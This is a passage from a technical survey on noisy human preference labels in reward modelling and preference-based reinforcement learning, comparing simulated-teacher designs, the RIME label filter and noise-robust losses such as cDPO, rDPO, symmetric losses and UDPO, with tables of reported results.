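Sun and colleagues used existing reward models to provide the true utilities, and each condition had 40,000 comparisons of responses from one of six language models. They trained a Bradley-Terry reward model and two ordinary classifiers. The classifiers ignore the pairing and learn to predict whether a single response won its comparison, and the predicted log-odds of winning serve as the response's reward. The researchers then used each trained model to pick the best of 500 responses to every test prompt, and scored the model by the true utility of its picks.

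The Bradley-Terry model did better than the classifiers when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong. Its score fell faster than theirs as errors increased, and the classifiers were generally ahead at error rates around 30%.

Logistic errors follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly at every temperature, and dividing all rewards by γ cannot change which of the 500 responses gets the highest reward. The decline must therefore come from estimation error, not from a wrong assumption about the noise. Sun and colleagues suggest that a response's overall chance of winning is easier to learn from noisy labels because it varies less than the response's chance against a particular opponent. They didn't test uniform flips, which would violate the Bradley-Terry formula.

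They also changed which responses were compared while keeping the temperature at 1. From ten ranked responses per prompt, they selected either the middle two or the best and worst. Training on the middle pairs often failed to produce a useful reward model. Comparing responses to different prompts improved the results substantially, since those responses differed more in utility. When they used the best and worst responses, comparing across prompts made little difference. Randomly selected pairs had about the same average utility gap as the middle pairs, so typical preference data may consist mostly of pairs with similar utility.

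The advantage of comparing across prompts depends on the assumption that only the utility gap determines how hard a comparison is. In the simulation, a recipe and a poem with a utility gap of 2 are as easy to compare as two versions of the same recipe with that gap. People may find the recipe and the poem much harder to compare. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) found, in experiments on choices between lotteries and between payments at different times, that measures of comparison difficulty strongly predict how often people contradict their own earlier choices.

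## Errors tied to what the options look like or who answers

Uniform flips don't depend on the options, and gap-dependent noise depends only on their utilities. Human errors may also depend on what the options look like, such as whether a detail is easy to miss, or on the habits of the person answering. Researchers can build these patterns into a simulated respondent.

### The teachers in B-Pref

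Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a set of simulated respondents, which they call teachers, for comparisons between short clips of robot behaviour. Each teacher is a program with access to the simulator's true reward at every time step. It handles a pair of clips in four steps:

1. If the total reward of both clips is below a skip threshold, discard the question.
2. If the two totals differ by less than a tie threshold, record a tie.
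3. Otherwise, draw a choice from a Bradley-Terry model.
4. Flip this choice with probability ε.

The formula in step 3 is

P(A over B) = σ(β(R(A) − R(B))), with R = Σ γ^(H−t) r_t

where r_t is the reward at time step t and H is the number of steps in the clip. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss, and as β grows, the program picks the better clip ever more reliably. A γ below 1 makes the teacher short-sighted by giving more weight to the end of the clip. Lee and colleagues changed one setting at a time:

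| Teacher | Setting | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | β infinite, γ = 1, no flips or thresholds | Always picks the clip with the higher total reward |
| Stoc | β = 1 | Chooses at random according to the Bradley-Terry model |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | Reverses 10% of the oracle's choices |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | Judges mostly by the end of the clip |
| Skip | Skip threshold above 0 | Discards questions about two poor clips |
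| Equal | Tie threshold above 0 | Records a tie when the clips are close |

With γ = 0.9, the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry 65% of the total weight. The skip and tie thresholds are 10% of the reward the robot currently earns in an average clip, so they rise as the robot improves.

The myopic teacher gives more weight to rewards near the end of a clip, so it errs only when the end is misleading about the whole. It gives the same answer every time, and its preferences never form a cycle, because the weighted sum of rewards is a utility function. Its answers match those of a perfectly consistent person who cares mainly about endings.

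Lee and colleagues tested two learning methods on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. The stronger method, PEBBLE, lets the robot explore without any reward before it learns from comparisons. Both methods learned efficiently from the oracle, skip and equal teachers, but often did poorly with the mistake and stoc teachers, which give wrong labels. On the harder walking task, which used a four-legged robot, ties and skipped questions were more useful than the oracle's answers. One likely reason is that a tie trains the reward model to keep the two rewards close, whereas a forced choice pushes them apart.

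Short-sightedness seems to matter less than random mistakes. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) trained PEBBLE with the oracle and myopic teachers, using five runs per condition. The myopic teacher lowered the average return (the total true reward in an episode) from 877 to 763 on Walker, a two-legged walking task, but made no difference with the four-legged robot.

### Why label smoothing didn't help

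Lee and colleagues also tried label smoothing, which replaces a recorded choice of 1 with 0.95 and a choice of 0 with 0.05. The gains were marginal with the mistake teacher on Walker. Cheng and colleagues repeated the test at a flip rate of 30%. Smoothing changed PEBBLE's return from 431 to 425 on Walker and from 125 to 117 with the four-legged robot. The success rate rose from 22% to 28% on one robot-arm task and fell from 9% to 4% on another. All four changes were well within the variation between runs.

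This may be because smoothing has, on average, the same effect on the training loss as flipping another 5% of the labels. Combining the two error rates turns a 10% flip rate into 14%, which shrinks the fitted gaps further. Smoothing can stop a network from becoming too confident about single labels, but it treats right and wrong labels alike.

### How RIME finds suspect labels

Cheng and colleagues' own method, RIME, adds a filter to PEBBLE. It relies on the observation that neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise wrong labels. A label that strongly contradicts the current reward model is therefore suspect. RIME measures the contradiction by the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gives to the recorded choice:

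- If the loss is below a lower threshold, RIME keeps the label.
- If it is above an upper threshold of 6.9, RIME reverses the label. This happens when the model gave the recorded choice a probability below 0.1%.
- If it is between the two, RIME leaves the comparison out of that update.

The lower threshold comes from a short argument. Suppose the loss on every correct label is at most ρ. The model then gives the correct choice a probability of at least exp(−ρ), so a flipped label has a probability of at most 1 − exp(−ρ), and its loss is at least

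−ln(1 − exp(−ρ)) ≈ −ln ρ + ρ/2

At ρ = 0.1, correct choices have a probability of at least 90.5%, and flipped labels have a loss of at least 2.35. In practice, RIME sets ρ to the largest loss among the labels it treated as correct in the last update. Because the robot keeps producing unfamiliar behaviour, RIME then adds a tolerance that starts at three standard deviations of the loss and falls to one during training.

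The argument fails for close comparisons. At a gap of 0.2, even a perfect reward model has a loss of 0.60 on the correct label and 0.80 on the wrong one. No loss threshold can reliably separate the two, and a filter strict enough to remove wrong labels would also remove many correct ones.

With uniform flips, RIME usually did better than PEBBLE. Averaged over five flip rates up to 30%, its success rate at pressing a button with a robot arm was 86%, compared with 50% for PEBBLE. On HalfCheetah, a running task, the two methods performed equally well. At a 30% flip rate, the filter alone raised the button-pressing success rate from 22% to 65%. The success rate reached 80% when Cheng and colleagues also trained the reward model before the first comparisons, so that the filter didn't start from random predictions.

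Five students without robotics training also judged clips of a simulated robot learning to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their answers contradicted a reward function written by experts, yet RIME learned consecutive backflips from 100 answers and clearly beat PEBBLE. The students may have judged some clips by different standards than the experts, so the 40% may not be purely an error rate.

### Noise as a function of the two clips

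Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested RIME with patterned errors. They describe a teacher by a noise function N(τ1, τ2), the probability that the teacher reverses the clean label for clips τ1 and τ2:

P(recorded choice is τ1) = P(clean choice is τ1)(1 − N) + P(clean choice is τ2)N

A constant N gives uniform flips. In the other variants, N depends on the clips:

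| Variant | Which comparisons get the wrong label |
|---|---|
| Similarity | Those between the most similar clips |
| Feature magnitude | Those between clips that differ in the size of a chosen feature, such as the force at the joints |
| Model uncertainty | Those where the current reward model predicts nearly equal totals |
| Hybrid | Those with a high weighted sum of an uncertainty score and a similarity or magnitude score |
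| Adversarial | Those where the wrong label fits the current reward model best |
| Language model | Those that a vision-language model gets wrong |

One similarity-based noise function is N = min(1, 1/d²), where d is the distance between the two clips. Li and colleagues measured this distance either directly or after a neural network compressed each clip into a short vector. They chose a cutoff that gave the desired flip rate.

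The uncertainty and adversarial variants also use a cutoff. At a flip rate of 20%, the 20% of comparisons that rank highest on the criterion all get the wrong label. Logistic noise is milder because it reverses at most half of the choices at any gap. It leaves close comparisons with little information, whereas a cutoff consistently gives them the wrong label.

The formula for feature magnitude is

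N = σ(β ln(1 + |Δ|) sign(Δ))

where Δ is the average size of the feature in the first clip minus that in the second, and β is a scale factor. Li and colleagues assume that N doesn't depend on the order of the clips, but this formula does. With β = 1 and Δ = 3, N is 80%, and swapping the clips lowers it to 20%. If the order is random, the average is 50% whatever the scale, so a separate cap on flips per batch must determine the flip rate.

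The uncertainty, hybrid and adversarial variants depend on the reward model being trained as well as the options. The wrong labels change during training and differ between learning methods, so the methods can't share one set of flipped labels. The adversarial variant also requires the clean labels, so it is a stress test rather than a model of how people answer.

### What the patterns did to RIME

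Li and colleagues used three walking and running tasks and three robot-arm tasks, flip rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and five runs per condition. RIME's average returns on the first three tasks at a flip rate of 30% were:

| Noise | Walker | HalfCheetah | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Feature magnitude | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| Similarity, direct distance | 517 | 381 | 214 |
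| Similarity, compressed clips | 663 | 369 | 230 |
| Model uncertainty | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Hybrid, direct distance | 369 | 295 | 156 |
| Hybrid, compressed clips | 267 | 433 | 150 |
| Hybrid, magnitude | 338 | 403 | 130 |
| Adversarial | 550 | 408 | 85 |

Across all four flip rates, the patterned variants gave lower returns than uniform flips in 30 of 32 cases on HalfCheetah and 24 of 32 on the four-legged robot task, but only 11 of 32 on Walker. At a flip rate of 10%, they gave lower returns in 83% of cases across the three tasks.

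These counts overstate the evidence because all eight variants are compared with the same uniform baseline. For the four-legged robot at 10%, uniform flips gave an average return of 575 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 270 and therefore a standard error of about 120. If those five runs happened to go well, all eight comparisons would be skewed in the same direction.

Some differences are too large for this explanation. On HalfCheetah at 30%, model uncertainty lowered the return from 473 to 182, a drop of more than four standard errors. At 40%, the return was still 309 with uniform flips, but about 2 with model uncertainty and about 0 with the direct-distance hybrid.

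A hybrid gave the lowest return in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and flip rate. However, three of the eight patterned variants were hybrids, and Li and colleagues tried several weights for the magnitude hybrid and reported the one they considered best for each condition. Uniform flips had no comparable setting to tune, so this selection may explain part of the difference.

The results from the robot-arm tasks are more consistent. Excluding feature-magnitude noise, the patterned variants gave lower returns than uniform flips in 45 of 48 cases. Feature-magnitude noise often reduced returns less than uniform flips did. At 40% noise on the button-pressing task, for example, the return was 2,907 with feature-magnitude noise and 1,238 with uniform flips.

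### Why patterned errors pass the filter

When the reward model rates two clips equally, it gives either label a probability of about 50% and a loss of about 0.69. At ρ = 0.5, RIME's lower threshold is 0.94 even before the added tolerance, so a wrong label on such a pair passes the filter. Model-uncertainty noise puts every wrong label on such pairs. The reward model then learns from consistently wrong labels on the pairs where it has no firm prediction to contradict them.

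Uniform flips also affect many comparisons that the model can already predict confidently. The flipped labels then have a large loss, so RIME can drop or reverse them. Feature-magnitude noise may be easier to handle for the same reason, if large differences in force often go with large differences in reward. Li and colleagues suggest instead that the network can learn to recognise clips with large forces as noisy.

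Similar clips usually have similar rewards, so ranking them wrongly does little harm even if the error passes the filter. This is probably why the direct-distance variant often did little harm on Walker. Similarity between the compressed clips is a less reliable sign of similar reward, because the compression network was trained to reproduce clips, not to predict their rewards.

On Walker, RIME earned higher returns with adversarial noise than with uniform flips at every rate, although adversarial noise should have harmed it most. This may be because adversarial noise targets pairs where the reward model already scores the wrong clip higher. The correct label for such a pair contradicts the model's prediction, so RIME might have discarded or reversed it anyway. Flipping that label therefore does less harm than flipping one RIME would have used.

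### When learning without a filter did better

Li and colleagues also trained PEBBLE, which has no noise filter, on the seven patterned variants other than adversarial noise. It had a higher return than RIME in 18 of 28 cases on HalfCheetah, 8 of 28 on Walker and 4 of 28 with the four-legged robot. The largest differences were on HalfCheetah:

| Flip rate | Uniform: RIME | Uniform: PEBBLE | Uncertainty: RIME | Uncertainty: PEBBLE | Distance hybrid: RIME | Distance hybrid: PEBBLE |
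|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 652 | 635 | 550 | 673 | 562 | 672 |
| 20% | 555 | 584 | 455 | 488 | 508 | 634 |
| 30% | 473 | 466 | 182 | 322 | 295 | 514 |
| 40% | 309 | 234 | 2 | 188 | 0 | 280 |

The distance hybrid stopped RIME from learning at a 40% error rate, but PEBBLE did slightly better with this noise than with uniform flips at every rate. Much of the damage must therefore come from how RIME handles the labels. If the reward model has learned a wrong ranking, RIME's filter can start to discard correct labels that contradict it, which reinforces the mistake.

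In the abstract, Li and colleagues go further and say that learning without a filter can outperform a noise-robust method in most settings. This is true only if RIME, the noise-robust method, has to beat several methods at once. They compared RIME with PEBBLE and two other methods without a filter, and RIME wasn't the best of the four in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% with the four-legged robot. But if all four methods were equally good, each would miss first place 75% of the time. Against PEBBLE alone, RIME had the higher return in 54 of 84 cases.

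Even with the uniform baseline, results differ between studies. On Walker with 30% of labels flipped, Cheng and colleagues report a return of 741 for RIME and 431 for PEBBLE, whereas Li and colleagues report 363 and 535. The two studies rank the methods in opposite order, so the Walker results don't show which method tolerates noise better.

Gao and colleagues found that the type of noise hardly mattered for language models at equal flip rates. The PEBBLE results are closer to that finding than the RIME results are. With PEBBLE, patterned noise gave a lower return than uniform flips in 48 of 84 cases, not far from half. With RIME and the same seven variants, it did so in 58. The type of noise probably matters more when a method is designed to detect wrong labels, since detection depends on where the errors are. It also matters more when errors consistently favour one answer, a kind of noise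 that Gao and colleagues did not test.

### Vision-language models as teachers

Li and colleagues also let three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, compare pairs of images. In CartPole, the goal is to balance a pole on a cart. In Soccer, a robot arm has to move a ball into a goal. For each model, they also trained with uniform flips at the model's own error rate:

| Task and model size | Error rate | Return with the model's labels | Return with uniform flips |
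|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, 7 billion parameters | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
| CartPole, 32 billion | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| CartPole, 72 billion | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |
| Soccer, 7 billion | 46.3% | 5 | 67 |
| Soccer, 32 billion | 35.6% | 301 | 362 |
| Soccer, 72 billion | 29.6% | 85 | 3 |

The smallest model was wrong almost half the time in CartPole, but its labels were much more useful than labels with the same number of uniform flips. According to Li and colleagues, most of its errors involved images with nearly equal pole angles, so the labels for clearly different images were mostly right. In the other five rows, the differences are smaller and mostly favour uniform flips. The larger models had only one run each.

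In Soccer, no model's labels were good enough to solve the task. One model's answer was that the ball was out of view when it was already in the goal. Li and colleagues conclude that language-model errors depend on features of the images, much like human errors. They support this with examples of wrong answers. The examples show that some errors have visible causes, but they don't show how the error rate changes with similarity.

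### Annotators with different error rates

Errors can also depend on who answers. Crowd-BT, a model published by Chen and colleagues in 2013, extends the Bradley-Terry model by learning how accurate each annotator is. If annotator k has accuracy η_k, the probability that she chooses A over B is

P_k(A over B) = η_k σ(u(A) − u(B)) + (1 − η_k) σ(u(B) − u(A))

This is the formula for uniform flips, but with a separate flip rate, ε_k = 1 − η_k, for each annotator. To simulate a group of annotators, a researcher assigns each one a flip rate, decides who answers which questions, and records who made each choice.

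Suppose three annotators have flip rates of 5%, 10% and 45%. If all three answer every question, the pooled data look exactly like uniform flips at the average rate of 20%. If they answer different questions, the error rate on each question depends on who answered it. A true gap of 1 between two options appears as 0.89 in the most careful annotator's answers and as 0.09 in the least careful annotator's. A researcher who ignored who answered each question would conclude that some options were nearly tied, when the gap only looked small because a careless annotator had compared them.

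Knowing who gave each answer is useful even when every annotator answers every question. For close comparisons, an answer's information is proportional to (1 − 2ε_k)², which is 0.81, 0.64 and 0.01 for these three annotators. Weighting the answers by reliability gives a total of 1.46, compared with 1.08 for pooling them equally. The weighted estimate is therefore as precise as a pooled estimate from 35% more answers. Leaving out the third annotator would achieve almost the same gain.

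A researcher can't tell from the choices alone which annotators are reliable. Replacing every η_k with 1 − η_k and reversing the sign of all utilities leaves every probability in the formula unchanged. The data therefore fit a careful crowd just as well as a crowd with the opposite preferences whose members usually report the wrong answer. The researcher has to rule out the second possibility by assumption, such as that most annotators are right more than half the time.

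Crowd-BT can also mistake taste for error. Suppose nine annotators prefer detailed summaries and a tenth prefers short ones, so that she agrees with the others on only 30% of the questions. The model would give her an accuracy of about 0.3 and treat each of her answers as weak evidence for the opposite choice. Simpson and Gurevych avoid this by giving each person a separate utility function:

utility of option a for person j = t(a) + Σ v_c(a) w_c(j)

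Here t(a) is the consensus utility, v_c(a) is how much of a hidden quality c option a has, and w_c(j) is the weight person j gives to c. The tenth annotator would get a negative weight on detail, and her answers would still count as evidence about how detailed each summary is.

A simulation can include both differences in taste and errors. Kim and Choi (2026), in *To Go Far, Go Together*, simulated users with different preferences for a moving robot's speed, energy use or height, and trained a reward model for each user. They tested both error-free answers and answers with noise from B-Pref. With 12 users, adding the noise lowered their method's average satisfaction score from 0.51 to 0.39 in one of four settings, but the score rose slightly in the other three. With only three runs per setting, the small increases may be due to chance.

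### Answers that switch between utility functions

One person may also use different standards for different questions. Suppose a reader compares two short summaries, A and B, by accuracy, and A is more accurate. When one of the options is a long summary, C, she judges by coverage instead, and on coverage B is best, C second and A last. She then chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. She would give the same three answers every time, so the cycle involves no randomness. Uniform flips on a strict order can't produce a cycle that repeats every time.

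Chau, González and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes*, simulated this kind of switching:

1. Generate 30 options and assign each of them one of L hidden states.
2. Give each option five observable features whose average depends on its state.
3. Draw a separate utility function for each pair of states.
4. For each comparison, use the function that belongs to the two options' states, and choose the option with the higher utility.

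With one state, there is a single utility function and no cycles. Two states require three functions, one for each state and one for comparisons between them, and five states require 15.

Chau and colleagues trained four models on 70% of the comparisons and predicted the rest, repeating the experiment 20 times. Three of the models were Gaussian processes, statistical models that assume similar inputs have similar outputs. One of these learned a single utility function. Another, the paper's own pairwise model, learned a preference strength g(A, B) directly for each pair. Its only restriction was that g(A, B) = −g(B, A), so it could represent cycles.

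The single-utility model's accuracy fell significantly as the number of states rose from one to two and then five, while the pairwise model's accuracy stayed fairly stable. But with one state and few comparisons, the single-utility model did better, because its assumption was correct and left it with less to learn.

The pairwise model was also more accurate than the single-utility model on four real datasets, although the difference was small for one of them. The datasets cover contests between chameleons, fights between lizards, American football results and citations between papers. On the chameleon contests, the pairwise model was 78% accurate and the single-utility model was 51% accurate. These results show that a single ranking can fit pairwise outcomes badly, but they don't show how often people switch standards, because none of the datasets records human choices between options.

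### What a single fitted utility represents

Fitting one utility per option to the reader's cyclic answers gives all three summaries the same utility if each pair appears equally often, as with Condorcet's paradox. These equal utilities match neither the summaries' accuracy nor their coverage.

The fitted ranking depends on how often each pair appears in the dataset. If the question about A and B appears twice as often as each of the other two questions, the fitted utilities are 0.84 for A, 0.42 for C and 0 for B. C ranks above B, although the reader always chooses B over C, because the dataset contains more of the comparisons that B loses.

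In such cases, a fitted utility summarises how well an option does against the opponents in the dataset, under whatever standards those comparisons led the reader to apply. If every pair appears equally often, the fitted utilities rank options by average win share, as in the result by Siththaranjan and colleagues. The utility can help predict an option's overall success, but it doesn't determine which option the reader would choose from a particular pair, and it may change when new options enter the dataset.

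A person may also switch standards from one occasion to the next instead of from pair to pair. Suppose she judges by accuracy 70% of the time and by brevity 30% of the time. If one summary leads by 2 on both, the fitted gap is 2. If it leads by 2 on accuracy but trails by 2 on brevity, she chooses it 65% of the time and the fitted gap is 0.63, which is less than the weighted average of the two gaps, 0.8. To someone who treats accuracy as the true utility, her answers seem to contain extra flips, concentrated in comparisons where accuracy and brevity conflict.

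When standards conflict, the researcher also has to decide whether to force the simulated respondent to choose. Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2023), in *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes*, repeated the simulation by Chau and colleagues with one and two states. In a second version, the respondent picked an option only if it was better on every utility function, and otherwise called the two options incomparable. With two states, a model that learned several utility functions from these answers predicted new answers more accurately than the other models did from forced choices. The comparison isn't entirely equal, because the two groups of models had to predict different kinds of answers.

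In another experiment, Benavoli and colleagues used five datasets in which every item had three measured qualities, such as the roughness, strength and elongation of a 3D-printed part. They treated each quality as a utility function. When two items were incomparable, they forced a choice either by coin toss or by taking the item better on two of the three qualities. In four of the five datasets, a single-utility model predicted the majority-rule choices more accurately than it predicted the choices made by coin toss. For the 3D-printed parts, its accuracy was 84% with the majority rule and 74% with coin tosses.

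## Correcting for a known overall flip rate

Uniform flips distort the fitted utilities predictably, so a researcher who knows the flip rate can correct the distortion without identifying the flipped choices. Most of the methods below use a single flip rate, ε, for the whole dataset, and one family of losses works without it.

These corrections all change the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Let z be the model's utility for the recorded choice minus its utility for the rejected option, so z is negative when the model prefers the rejected option. The ordinary loss for reward models and DPO is ℓ(z) = −log σ(z), and ℓ(−z) is the loss if the opposite choice had been recorded.

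### Building the flips into the likelihood

The most direct correction is to fit the probability of the recorded choice with flips included, which covers both an unflipped choice and a flipped opposite one:

noise-aware loss = −log [(1 − ε)σ(z) + εσ(−z)]

This is the Crowd-BT formula with the same accuracy for every annotator. At ε = 0.05, it is also the formula Christiano and colleagues used when they assumed that 10% of answers were random. If clean choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and ε is right, the fitted utilities approach the true ones as the dataset grows.

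Image classification researchers call this approach forward correction, because it adds the noise to the model's predictions before comparing them with the noisy labels. A network can still memorise flipped labels under this loss. *Label Noise* (2023) addresses this by using the minimum achievable loss that noisy labels imply. At ε = 0.2, even a perfect model has an average noise-aware loss of at least 0.50 on new comparisons. If the training loss falls well below that, the network is fitting the flipped labels.

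### Label smoothing

Label smoothing, which Lee and colleagues tried with the mistake teacher, is a weighted average of the losses for the two possible choices:

smoothed loss = (1 − ε)ℓ(z) + εℓ(−z)

This is called conservative DPO, or cDPO, when applied to DPO. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) describes it as setting the target probability of the recorded choice to 1 − ε instead of 1. For a single comparison at ε = 0.2, the loss is lowest at a gap of 1.39, and widening the gap further raises it.

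Chowdhury and colleagues derive the smoothed loss from the noise-aware one. The noise-aware loss takes the logarithm of an average probability, while the smoothed loss averages the logarithms of the probabilities. Because the logarithm is concave, the smoothed loss is always at least as large as the noise-aware loss.

The two losses lead to different utilities, however, because smoothing acts like a second round of flips. If the data already contain 20% flips, smoothing at ε = 0.2 raises the effective rate to 32%. On such data, an ordinary fit shrinks a true utility gap of 1 to 0.57 and a gap of 3 to 1.22. Smoothing shrinks them further, to 0.34 and 0.68.

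### The unbiased loss

Chowdhury and colleagues proposed robust DPO, or rDPO, which subtracts the opposite loss instead of adding it:

unbiased loss = [(1 − ε)ℓ(z) − εℓ(−z)] / (1 − 2ε)

Its average over random flips equals the ordinary loss on the clean label. To see why, let z be the gap in favour of the clean choice. With probability 1 − ε the label is unflipped and the loss is the formula above. With probability ε the label is flipped, and z and −z trade places. In the average,

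- ℓ(z) has the coefficient [(1 − ε)² − ε²] / (1 − 2ε), which is 1 because (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε;
- ℓ(−z) has the coefficient [−(1 − ε)ε + ε(1 − ε)] / (1 − 2ε), which is 0.

Only ℓ(z) remains. The proof works for any loss function, so the same correction applies to reward models.

For the logistic loss, ℓ(−z) is always ℓ(z) + z, which simplifies both formulas:

smoothed loss = ℓ(z) + εz

unbiased loss = ℓ(z) − εz / (1 − 2ε)

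Smoothing penalises a large gap in favour of the recorded choice, while the unbiased loss rewards one. For a single comparison, a flexible network can lower the unbiased loss without limit by widening this gap, even if the recorded choice is a flip.

The correction is right only on average, and individual losses vary more as ε approaches 0.5. At a gap of 1, the standard deviation caused by flips is 0.67 at ε = 0.2, 2.4 at ε = 0.4 and 25 at ε = 0.49. Chowdhury and colleagues note that skipping the division by 1 − 2ε keeps the variance bounded and doesn't change the best fit. But it shrinks the loss differences between good and bad models by the same factor, so the estimates don't become more precise.

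### One comparison at ε = 0.2

Suppose the model scores A 1 point higher than B, and the clean choice is A. The recorded choice is then A with probability 80% and B with probability 20%.

| Loss | Recorded choice A | Recorded choice B | Average over flips | Fitted gap if the true gap is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Noise-aware | 0.45 | 1.02 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Smoothed | 0.51 | 1.11 | 0.63 | 0.34 |
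| Unbiased | −0.02 | 1.65 | 0.31 | 1.00 |

The unbiased loss averages 0.31, the same as the ordinary loss on the clean label. The noise-aware loss has a different average but gives the same fitted gap because its predictions account for the flips. The last column assumes unlimited comparisons of A and B, with clean choices that follow the Bradley-Terry model.

### Symmetric losses

Some losses tolerate uniform flips without using ε at all. A loss is symmetric if ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) equals the same constant K for every z. Its average over flips is then

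(1 − ε)ℓ(z) + ε(K − ℓ(z)) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(z) + εK

When a loss is symmetric, meaning that ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) equals the same constant K at every gap z, flips multiply the expected loss by a positive number and add a constant. The model with the lowest loss on clean labels therefore also has the lowest expected loss on flipped ones. The logistic loss isn't symmetric, because ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is 1.39 at a gap of 0 and 3.10 at a gap of 3. The sigmoid loss, σ(−z), is symmetric with K = 1. So is the ramp loss, which falls in a straight line from 1 at z = −1 to 0 at z = 1 and is flat outside that range.

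A symmetric loss can recover which option has the higher utility, but not by how much. If people choose A over B 55% of the time, the sigmoid loss is lowest at an infinite utility gap, just as it would be at 95%. Under the ramp loss, every gap of 1 or more is equally good.

The losses also differ in how strongly each comparison pulls the model towards its recorded choice during training. At ε = 0.2, the strength of this pull is:

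| Model's gap for the recorded choice | Ordinary | Noise-aware | Smoothed | Unbiased | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −0.15 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 1.06 | 0.20 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 1.29 | 0.05 |

In the bottom row, the model strongly disagrees with the label. Once the model has learned something, these are the labels most likely to be flipped. The ordinary and unbiased losses have their largest gradients here. The unbiased loss relies on correct labels elsewhere to offset the flipped ones, which works on average but can make training unstable. Under the noise-aware and sigmoid losses, these comparisons have little effect on training.

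This may explain an older result from image classification. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) found that forward correction often did better than backward correction, which is the counterpart of the unbiased loss. Both methods are correct with unlimited data, so the paper attributed the difference to backward correction being harder to optimise.

### A test with handwritten digits

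Nishimori and colleagues tested symmetric losses on pairs of images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The reward of each image was its digit, so an image of a 7 had a reward of 7. They drew 10,000 training choices from the Bradley-Terry model and flipped up to 40% of them. They then trained a small neural network for 100 passes over the data and measured how often it gave the larger digit the higher reward on 1,000 test pairs. The table shows the average accuracy over five seeds:

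| Loss | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (ordinary) | 89.8% | 80.8% | 73.9% | 66.2% | 58.3% |
| Sigmoid | 91.2% | 88.9% | 85.6% | 80.9% | 68.8% |
| Ramp | 92.2% | 89.9% | 86.8% | 82.2% | 70.8% |
| Unhinged | 77.7% | 76.9% | 74.0% | 70.0% | 61.6% |

The unhinged loss, 1 − z, is also symmetric, and it shows that tolerance to flips doesn't by itself make a loss accurate. Its accuracy fell the least as the flip rate rose to 30%, but it started so low that it only matched the logistic loss at 20%.

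The sigmoid and ramp losses clearly did better than the logistic loss, but symmetry only partly explains this. With unlimited data, the logistic loss would also rank the digits correctly here, because uniform flips preserve the order when all pairs are about equally common. Its accuracy probably fell because the network memorised flipped labels during 100 passes over the data. The sigmoid and ramp losses make this less likely because their gradients are smaller for labels that strongly contradict the model's predictions.

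The experiment measured only the order of the rewards. Since the true rewards were known, the researchers could also have tested the main weakness of symmetric losses by checking whether the fitted gap between a 9 and a 1 was eight times the gap between a 2 and a 1.

They then trained Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters on 20,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. GPT-4o-mini compared the model's responses with reference responses, using ten seeds to generate them. These were the win rates on UltraFeedback:

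| Method | No flips | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 60.3% | 58.3% | 57.0% | 55.5% |
| cDPO | 60.2% | 56.8% | 55.4% | 54.4% |
| rDPO | 60.4% | 58.1% | 56.6% | 55.2% |
| Sigmoid loss | 63.3% | 63.5% | 62.8% | 60.7% |

The sigmoid loss led DPO by 3.0 points without added flips and by 5.2 points at a 40% flip rate, so the added flips account for less than half of its final lead. On HH-RLHF, its lead grew from 1.3 to 2.5 points.

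The poor result for rDPO is hard to interpret because the paper's appendix prints the rDPO formula with a plus sign where the unbiased loss has a minus. The plus sign would make the formula label smoothing multiplied by a constant, so if the code has the same error, the experiment never tested the unbiased loss. The error may be only a misprint. The printed formula for cDPO is also wrong, and the win rates rule out that the code used it, because it would have taught the model the opposite preferences. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) also gives the smoothing formula under the name rDPO, so published results for rDPO are hard to compare without checking the sign in the code.

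### A test on three text datasets

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, tested a loss that they call UDPO for language models and URM for reward models:

−log [(exp(z) + a) / (exp(z) + 1)], with a = ε / (1 − ε)

This loss equals the noise-aware loss apart from a constant, which doesn't affect training. Despite its name, it isn't the unbiased loss of Chowdhury and colleagues.

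They used HH-RLHF, Reddit summaries and UltraFeedback, but added flips of 20% and 40% only to the first two. On those, they trained Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 1.7 billion. GPT-5 compared each trained model's responses to 1,000 prompts with those of the model before preference training. Averaged over both models and both datasets, the win rates were:

| Method | No added flips | 20% | 40% |
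|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 76.7% | 69.7% | 59.7% |
| cDPO | 73.7% | 68.0% | 59.8% |
| rDPO | 84.3% | 79.5% | 75.0% |
| UDPO | 86.3% | 85.0% | 76.8% |

Smoothing didn't help, as its bias would suggest, but the other two corrections did. In a small check with three human judges and 100 prompts, UDPO led DPO by 5 points, compared with 9 points when GPT-5 was the judge.

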